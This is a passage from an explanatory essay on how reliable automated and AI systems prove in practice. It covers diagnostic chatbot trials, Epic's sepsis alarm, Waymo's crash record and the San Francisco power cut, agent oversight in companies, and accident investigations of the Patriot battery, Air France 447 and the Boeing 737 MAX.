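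Prof. Valmed's own accuracy helps to explain the result. Working alone, it put the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, which was better than the physicians' first guesses but no better than physicians who had looked things up. Those who copied its answers could therefore gain little over the other group. A CE mark allows a company to sell such software but does not show that doctors diagnose better with it than with a search engine.

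The physicians who used Prof. Valmed became more confident than their results justified. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. The researchers found signs that many of these physicians relied too much on the software. However, the other group was overconfident too, and Yesil Science reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups. Looking up an answer may make doctors overconfident whether or not an AI supplies it.

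The trial was too small to show that the software makes no difference to accuracy. Judging by the percentages, 42 of 126 answers were right with Prof. Valmed and 42 of 120 without it. If one treats the answers as independent, the software could have lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points or raised it by ten. The trial also used only three cases. A system that always solved one and never the other two would score 33.3%, and adding a fourth could change its score a great deal.

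An earlier trial by several of the same researchers had a more favourable result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that medical students diagnosed cases significantly more accurately with a language model than with conventional resources. They also did better than the model alone, which people working with an AI rarely do. But they took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the other students. The extra time may mean that they questioned the model's suggestions instead of copying them. Students may also gain more than physicians from an aid because they know less, and the trials used different software and cases.

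### Members of the public with a chatbot

People without medical training have even less knowledge to check an AI's advice against, and they also have to decide what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested how well they manage. In the study, 1,298 participants in Britain each imagined being a patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

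Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the illnesses that led them to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant illnesses.

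The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant illness appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

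On average, the models' success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when they had to rely on what a participant told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

The second loss was larger, as about half or more of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant illness left it out of their final answer. The chatbots had mentioned an average of 2.2 illnesses per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant, and the participants had no indication of which ones to believe. Of the illnesses they then listed, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

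The models were partly responsible for the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would also have asked about symptoms the patient had not mentioned. The models did not need to do this when working alone, because the scenario contained all the information.

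Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming at least one relevant illness compared with chatbot users, and they were also more likely to name a dangerous one. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do, but only 43% of all these decisions were right, and both groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time, so even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have made the wrong choice.

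The participants were healthy people who earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache can describe it without consulting a script and has more reason to read the answer carefully, but may also be frightened or confused. The participants used the models between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users will do better.

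Repeating the experiment with a newer model would require new volunteers, unless another AI could play the patient. When Bean's team tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant illness 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Their success on a given scenario also didn't predict how well people would do on it. Tests with simulated patients may therefore miss the failures that matter most to real patients.

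### A chatbot that asks the questions

A chatbot might lose less information if it conducted the interview itself. Google designed its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) to do this. AMIE asks about the patient's complaint, keeps a list of possible diagnoses and chooses further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct any mistakes.

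In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Brodeur also led the experiment with emergency records described earlier, but this was a separate study, funded by Google's parent company, Alphabet. One hundred patients answered AMIE's questions by typing, up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner, who was sent a transcript.

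A physician watched every conversation live and had instructions to stop it if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed by the AI, asked to stop, or might suffer clinical harm. No physician stopped a conversation. AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each patient. The final diagnosis was on the list for 88 of the 98 patients and came first for 55. Graders who did not know who wrote each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and those of the clinic's staff, but they rated the staff's plans as more practical and better value. The staff had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript.

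These results suggest that a chatbot can take a useful history from a cooperative patient. Staff read the transcript and answered a survey for 44 visits, and for 33 of them they said the transcript had helped them prepare. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE made patients better or worse off.

The supervisors stopped no conversations for safety reasons, but they did intervene. Brodeur and colleagues report three interventions, two of which concerned emergencies, where an omission would matter most. In one, the physician asked more questions to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*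 (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations.

### How much danger 98 safe conversations leave open

There were no safety stops in 98 conversations, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study period. If every patient had talked to AMIE first, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 safety stops.

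Even that limit holds only if all 98 patients used the same system. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched AMIE's model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long. For each model separately, the upper limit is about 6%.

The limit also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already removed anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded people known to be pregnant and those who had booked about a mental health problem. Patients also had to have a laptop or desktop computer and a single main complaint. AMIE therefore never had to send anyone to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that its ability to do so with real patients is untested. These exclusions were sensible precautions for a first study, but they removed most of the critical cases.

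Two patients who began talking to AMIE turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although they had given the clinic a different reason for their visit. The researchers removed them from the study. A clinic that used AMIE every day would also see such patients, and could not leave them out of its results.

A safety stop is also an imperfect measure of serious failure. It records only danger that a supervisor recognised during the conversation, so it would not count a plausible wrong diagnosis that harmed the patient a month later. The supervisors described their role as mostly observing, and people's attention tends to fade during that kind of work. But they were physicians watching one conversation at a time, and other physicians later read the transcripts to judge their quality, so someone would probably have noticed an obvious danger.

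A randomised trial could at least show whether patients do better with an automated system than without it. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces such a trial with patients who see their doctors online.

### Why most trials are too small for rare disasters

Randomly assigning patients removes many sources of error, but a randomized trial can still be too small to detect rare harms. If a chatbot's advice severely harms one patient in 500 and usual care severely harms one in 1,000, a trial with 500 patients in each group would expect one case of severe harm with the chatbot and half a case with usual care. Such a trial would have a 53% chance of recording no more cases of severe harm with the chatbot than with usual care, even though the chatbot's rate of severe harm is twice as high. To have an 80% chance of detecting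 the difference, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group.

MASAI could provide useful evidence on missed cancers because it had more than 100,000 participants, and about one woman in 600 had an interval cancer. But it was too small to establish whether AI reduced the number of interval cancers. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Showing that AI reduces deaths from breast cancer would be harder still, because such deaths are rarer than interval cancers over the same period and take longer to occur.

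Researchers could run smaller trials by enrolling mainly high-risk patients, such as people with chest pain. But an ethics committee will reasonably want a doctor to supervise these patients, and the trial cannot count the disasters that the doctor prevents, even though they would have happened with the AI alone.

Large trials also take time, and AI products change quickly. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results almost five years later. That delay may be tolerable for a program that reads mammograms, but Google replaced AMIE's model halfway through an eight-month study. A chatbot trial long enough to count rare disasters might measure the safety of a model no longer in use.

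## Records of systems in everyday use

Machines in everyday use are exposed to far more emergencies than a trial can include. However, many of their failures go unreported, and the people who count the failures often do not know how many times the machine worked.

### Defibrillators that failed

US law requires any defibrillator failure in which the patient dies to be reported to the Food and Drug Administration, according to Cardiovascular Business. In *Analysis of automated external defibrillator device failures*, DeLuca, Simpson and colleagues (2012) examined all such reports from June 1993 to October 2008 and counted 1,150 failed defibrillation attempts.

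| What happened | Reports |
|---|---|
| The device never switched on | 37 |
| It did not finish analysing the heart rhythm | 252 |
| It recommended a shock but did not deliver one | 524 |
| It announced that its batteries were low | 54 |
| It switched off unexpectedly | 110 |
| The operator disagreed with its analysis | 149 |

Nearly half of the failures came at the last step, after the device had determined that the patient needed a shock. Checking that a defibrillator switches on would have revealed very few of these faults. DeLuca and colleagues found that the device's self-test also missed some conditions that later made devices shut down. TheBigRedGuide describes an FDA alert about certain Powerheart and CardioVive defibrillators, whose green "rescue-ready" light could come on even when internal components had failed.

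These failures did not cause all 1,150 deaths. Many of the patients would have died anyway, and in 13% of cases a backup device delivered a shock. Some of the 149 operators who disagreed with the device may have been mistaken, because a defibrillator should withhold a shock when it cannot correct the heart rhythm. The reports were often incomplete, and the first two reviewers agreed on the most likely cause only 56% of the time.

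The reports also do not give a failure rate. No one knows exactly how often people try to use these devices, according to the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's *Portable defibrillators need regular maintenance to prevent failures*. If people tried to use them 10,000 times a year over the 15 years, 1,150 failures would be about 0.8% of attempts. With 100,000 attempts a year, the rate would be less than 0.08%. Unreported failures would raise either figure.

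Inspectors can avoid this problem by visiting devices on ordinary days and counting how many are ready. The share that are not ready on a random day estimates the probability of failure on demand, as in the earlier battery example. *Trends in maintenance status and usability of public automated external defibrillators* covers 23,619 public devices from 2013 to 2017. Inspectors judged 15.4% of them not ready for use, and the yearly figure ranged from 10% to 22%.

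Most of the devices that were not ready (3,051 of 3,646) had invalid electrodes, the pads that carry the shock to the chest. Malfunctions affected 807 devices and bad batteries affected 677, and some devices had more than one fault. The 15.4% figure may overestimate how often devices fail when needed, because expired pads may still work. It may also be an underestimate, because an inspector who does not discharge the device can miss the most common fault in DeLuca's reports.

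The inspectors also found that 44% of the defibrillators were not usable around the clock, usually because people could not get to them at certain hours. A working defibrillator in a locked office can't help someone who collapses outside at night, but a database of device failures would not include it.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Hospitals know how many patients they treat, so researchers can calculate failure rates for software that monitors patients. The best-studied example is an alarm for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis is involved in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, whose medical-record software serves more than half of American patients, developed a program that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the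 risk passes a threshold.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a proprietary program for predicting sepsis before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They checked the program's scores against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The program missed 1,709 of these, so its sensitivity was 33%. It raised an alarm in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total), and only 12% of those hospitalisations involved sepsis.

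An alarm that picked 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, so Epic's alarm caught less than twice as many as chance would. It was even less useful for finding patients the staff had overlooked. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alarm.

Epic had reported a much higher *area under the curve* (AUC), 0.76 to 0.83, than the 0.63 Wong's team found. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

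In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients.

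A later study at the same university measured how much the program depended on doctors' suspicions. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), its scores ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Predictions made after doctors already suspect sepsis come too late to be of much use.

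Conditions in a hospital can also change after it installs an alarm. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused Epic's alarms because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the program may have become less accurate because the mix of patients had changed. It adds that even accurate alarms can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

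A weak alarm can still help if the right people respond to it. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's warnings. Because this trial was randomised, it is better evidence about patients' health than any comparison of scores. But the warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so a hospital that only displayed them on a screen might not see the same benefit.

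### What Epic changed

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in August 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's, the company adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis and replaced the statistical model with a more flexible one that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It did better than the old version at every site. To compare sites fairly, the researchers set each alarm's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

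| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version also remained useful, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a related test. Epic therefore seems to have largely fixed the old version's most serious fault.

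About three-quarters or more of the patients flagged by the sepsis warning system did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

The program also performs poorly in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore its scores in that period. This excluded 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis. At Michigan, where the share was highest, counting the excluded patients as missed would lower sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Many of these patients were probably already seeing an emergency doctor, so the alarm may have mattered less to them than to patients who got worse on a ward.

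A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, casts doubt on the usual way of calculating such figures. Researchers often count only a patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, which hides many of the earlier false alarms. By that method, the new version had an AUC of 0.86 at three hospitals near Boston, with about six false alarms for each true one. When Tuttle's team instead checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each true one. The second method better reflects the experience of a nurse, who has to deal with each alarm without knowing what will happen next.

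Many hospitals silence a patient's alarm for some hours after it goes off, to reduce the burden on staff. Wong's team recommended this in 2026, but Tuttle calculated that eight hours of silence reduced the AUC to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, and the silence that followed suppressed a later, useful one. Unlike Wong's hospitals, Tuttle's had not adjusted the program to their own patients, so the loss might be smaller elsewhere. A hospital can measure the effect by replaying its old records with and without the silent period.

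By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health-care organisations still used the old one, so their patients did not benefit from the improvement.

### Computer-aided mammography and recalled devices

In 1998, the FDA approved the first program for *computer-aided detection*, an earlier kind of medical software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The evidence for these programs came largely from studies in which radiologists read selected images. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, soon began to pay extra for their use, and they spread to most breast-screening clinics, though they proved disappointing.

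In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 they had read without it. The radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They found the same number of cancers per 1,000 women either way, and were about equally good at recognizing when women did not have cancer.

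The women and clinics in the two groups may have differed, because the software was not assigned at random. But 107 of the radiologists had worked both with and without it, so Lehman's team could compare them with themselves. These radiologists detected 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. Some may have looked less carefully at areas the software had not marked, which would be an omission error. The records do not show where anyone looked, so they cannot be used to confirm this.

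These results show that performance on selected images was a poor guide to the benefit in ordinary clinics. They do not apply to newer software such as the program in the Swedish MASAI trial, which uses different methods and had a much better record.

The FDA has since cleared hundreds of devices that use AI. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Tinglong Dai and colleagues found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 such devices, about 6%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason, and recalls tended to be more frequent for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

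About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Many of the devices were new, and a device cleared a year ago cannot yet have been recalled in its fifth year, so this figure does not establish that AI devices fail unusually early. A low number of recalls does not prove that the devices are safe either. A company recalls a device only after someone notices a fault, and a program that misses one tumour in ten may draw no complaints. Like defibrillator reports, recalls also do not measure how often people used the device or how many patients it harmed.

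### Doctors who had become used to AI

Records can also show what happens to people's skills after they start using an automated system. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others.

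The researchers looked at the examinations that doctors did without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the result attracted attention as possible evidence of the loss of skill that Bainbridge had predicted.

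The main objection is that the researchers compared one period with another instead of randomising, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been more hurried. Patients in the second period may also have been healthier, although the researchers adjusted for some differences between the two groups.

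The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If lost skill were the only change, one would expect the software to make up for more of the loss. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection rates fell both with and without the software, though with these numbers of patients the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

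Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have come to expect a highlighted box and searched less actively when none appeared, a habit they could perhaps reverse quickly. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it on similar patients.

### Waymo's crash record

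Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes the number of miles they travel with nobody at the wheel, which had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
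| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in about three serious crashes, and that human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. The company has an interest in the result, but it takes its crash counts from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

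Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers involves some judgement. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the advantage over a sober and attentive driver must be smaller.

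The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has independently checked Waymo's record. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to the company's own figure.

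Waymo's advantage varied between cities. It had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others do not publish their driverless mileage, so their safety is hard to judge from crash reports.

It is still uncertain whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show this, but their figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance, so even if Waymo had none, the difference would only just be statistically convincing. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and it makes driverless taxis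 one of the best examples of a machine that has proved dependable in ordinary use.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting in the road added to the congestion.

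The cars handled the power cut well at first. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city officials that the difficulty came as the power cut lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the requests had worked during smaller power cuts. Testing one car would not have revealed the problem, as in the earlier example of 20 cars that share one remote operator.

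Waymo's account includes little about emergency services, but city officials reported more. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he heard Waymo's cars were blocking some emergency vehicles and called the company's chief executive to ask that the cars be removed. Waymo told the state regulator in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its own filing to the regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said its records could not give a complete picture.

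Emergency workers also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo told a hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, because one power cut overwhelmed both the remote workers who were meant to get the cars moving and the hotline that served as the backup.

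Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but a stationary taxi obstructs a fire engine behind it in either case.

Hardly any of this would show up in Waymo's crash statistics, because a car that stops in the road and blocks an ambulance has not crashed. Waymo's cars can therefore be much less likely than human drivers to injure someone on an ordinary day and still, as a fleet, get in the way during a city-wide emergency. The power cut would have caused congestion without them, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they added or whether any patient was harmed.

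Waymo can now send its cars a message during a regional power cut that lets them cross dark signals without asking for help, Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check. If none of the 7,000 crossings led to a crash, the rule of three puts the risk below about one in 2,300 per crossing. That limit is not very reassuring for a fleet that may cross thousands of dark signals in one evening, and remote workers had approved some of the 7,000 crossings.

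### AI agents at work

Companies that use AI agents also have to decide when a machine should stop and ask. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan and colleagues, draws on a survey of 306 people who build or run agents and on detailed interviews with 20 teams. Participants reported reliability as their main obstacle, because it was hard to make sure an agent's work was correct.

Most teams dealt with this by limiting what their agents could do. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams let an agent read a company's data but not change it, so a mistake would produce a bad suggestion instead of a deleted record. About three-quarters of the teams relied mainly on people to judge the results.

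Short tasks are appealing because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes ten steps without error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. An alert person who reviews the work after every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

The survey describes what teams did, so it cannot show how often their agents failed or whether the limits prevented serious harm. It also mostly reached people whose agents were already in use or close to it, so teams that had given up because their agents were too unreliable were less likely to be included. Agents have become more capable since 2025, and companies may respond by letting them take more steps. That may be sensible where an agent's mistakes are easy to reverse. An agent that can send money or change a patient's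 prescription needs a much better record first, and a company that has only let its agent make suggestions will have no such record.

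## Accident investigations

Records of everyday use can show how often a system fails, but they seldom explain how it fails. Official investigators can often obtain the logs, recordings and interviews needed to trace a single failure from its cause to the people it harmed.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 other people. A Patriot battery, which combines a radar and a computer with missile launchers, was on duty to protect the nearby air base but did not fire.

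GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the computer's clock. When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses its velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes only signals from that area, called the range gate. If the missile is outside the range gate, the system loses track of it.

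The clock counted time in tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each tick, and the loss grew for as long as the system ran.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
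|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.028 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.069 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.343 seconds | 687 metres |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move to a new site every few hours. The batteries in Saudi Arabia stayed in one place and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles per hour. Faster targets and longer running times both made the range gate shift further.

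On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Tracking failed at a 50% shift, which the data implied would happen after 20 hours, but GAO found that officials did not calculate this limit. They assumed that no one ran a battery for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

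Restarting the battery would have reset its clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. A crew that restarted every 12 hours would have lost about 0.2% of its operating time and stayed well within the 20-hour limit. A battery restarted only every 100 hours would have been unable to track a Scud for the last 80 hours before each restart.

American commanders had also decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, which is how the fault was discovered. After the attack, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times. A restart would not necessarily have saved the soldiers, because a battery that tracked the Scud might still have failed to destroy it.

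### Air France 447

Unlike the Patriot's crew, the crew of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, had to take over within seconds. At 02:10:05 UTC on 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, causing their readings to disagree. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode that lacks the usual stall protection. The captain had already left the cockpit, leaving two co-pilots at the controls (AINonline, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012).

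According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, one of the co-pilots then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. Neither co-pilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and they were late to notice that the aircraft had left its flight path.

The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed until it *stalled*, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. From 02:10:51, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute of the first failure, and the captain returned to the cockpit about half a minute later. To recover from the stall, the crew had to push the nose down and keep it there, but they did not. The aircraft hit the Atlantic at 02:14:28, four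 minutes and 23 seconds after the emergency began, killing all 228 people on board.

The design of the stall warning may have confused the pilots. Whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers rejected the sensor readings that triggered the warning. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again when a pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose, which would have made the right action seem wrong. But this design explains only the later part of the accident, because by then the crew had already heard the warning for almost a minute.

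Bainbridge had warned about this kind of sudden takeover. The co-pilots had not practised flying by hand at cruising altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. After the accident, the European regulator required airlines to replace the type of probe that had iced up. The investigators recommended more training in manual flying and stall recovery, and asked regulators to consider a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air.

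### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Airbus's autopilot switched itself off when its data became unreliable, but on the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS kept acting on false data from one sensor. Boeing had added MCAS to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too steeply while a pilot was flying by hand. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

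On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia about 11 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high, and the automated flight-control system MCAS pushed it down. When the pilots corrected this with the switches on their control wheels, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times.

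The pilots could have stopped MCAS by switching off the motor it used. Boeing expected them to do this because an older emergency procedure covered similar movements of the tail, but Boeing's manuals did not tell them that MCAS existed. In a report on both accidents, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in the company's safety assessment.

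The faulty sensor that activated MCAS also set off other alarms. The pilots' controls shook to warn of a stall, and messages appeared about conflicting speed and altitude readings. According to Aerospace America, Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to MCAS while these alerts were going off at once. Its test pilots therefore faced a much clearer problem than the airline pilots did.

The assumption about pilots also lowered the reliability required of MCAS. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is once in a billion flight hours. If MCAS failed at the higher rate, pilots would have to recover from all but one in 10,000 failures for the whole system to meet the stricter limit.

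Three crews are known to have faced this failure, and only one recovered. That crew was flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them find the right switches. The Ethiopian pilots knew the procedure from warnings issued after the first accident, and they switched off the motor that moves the tail surface. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

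Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the US aviation regulator, including better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots will respond to failures. Before US airlines resumed flights in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too high.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

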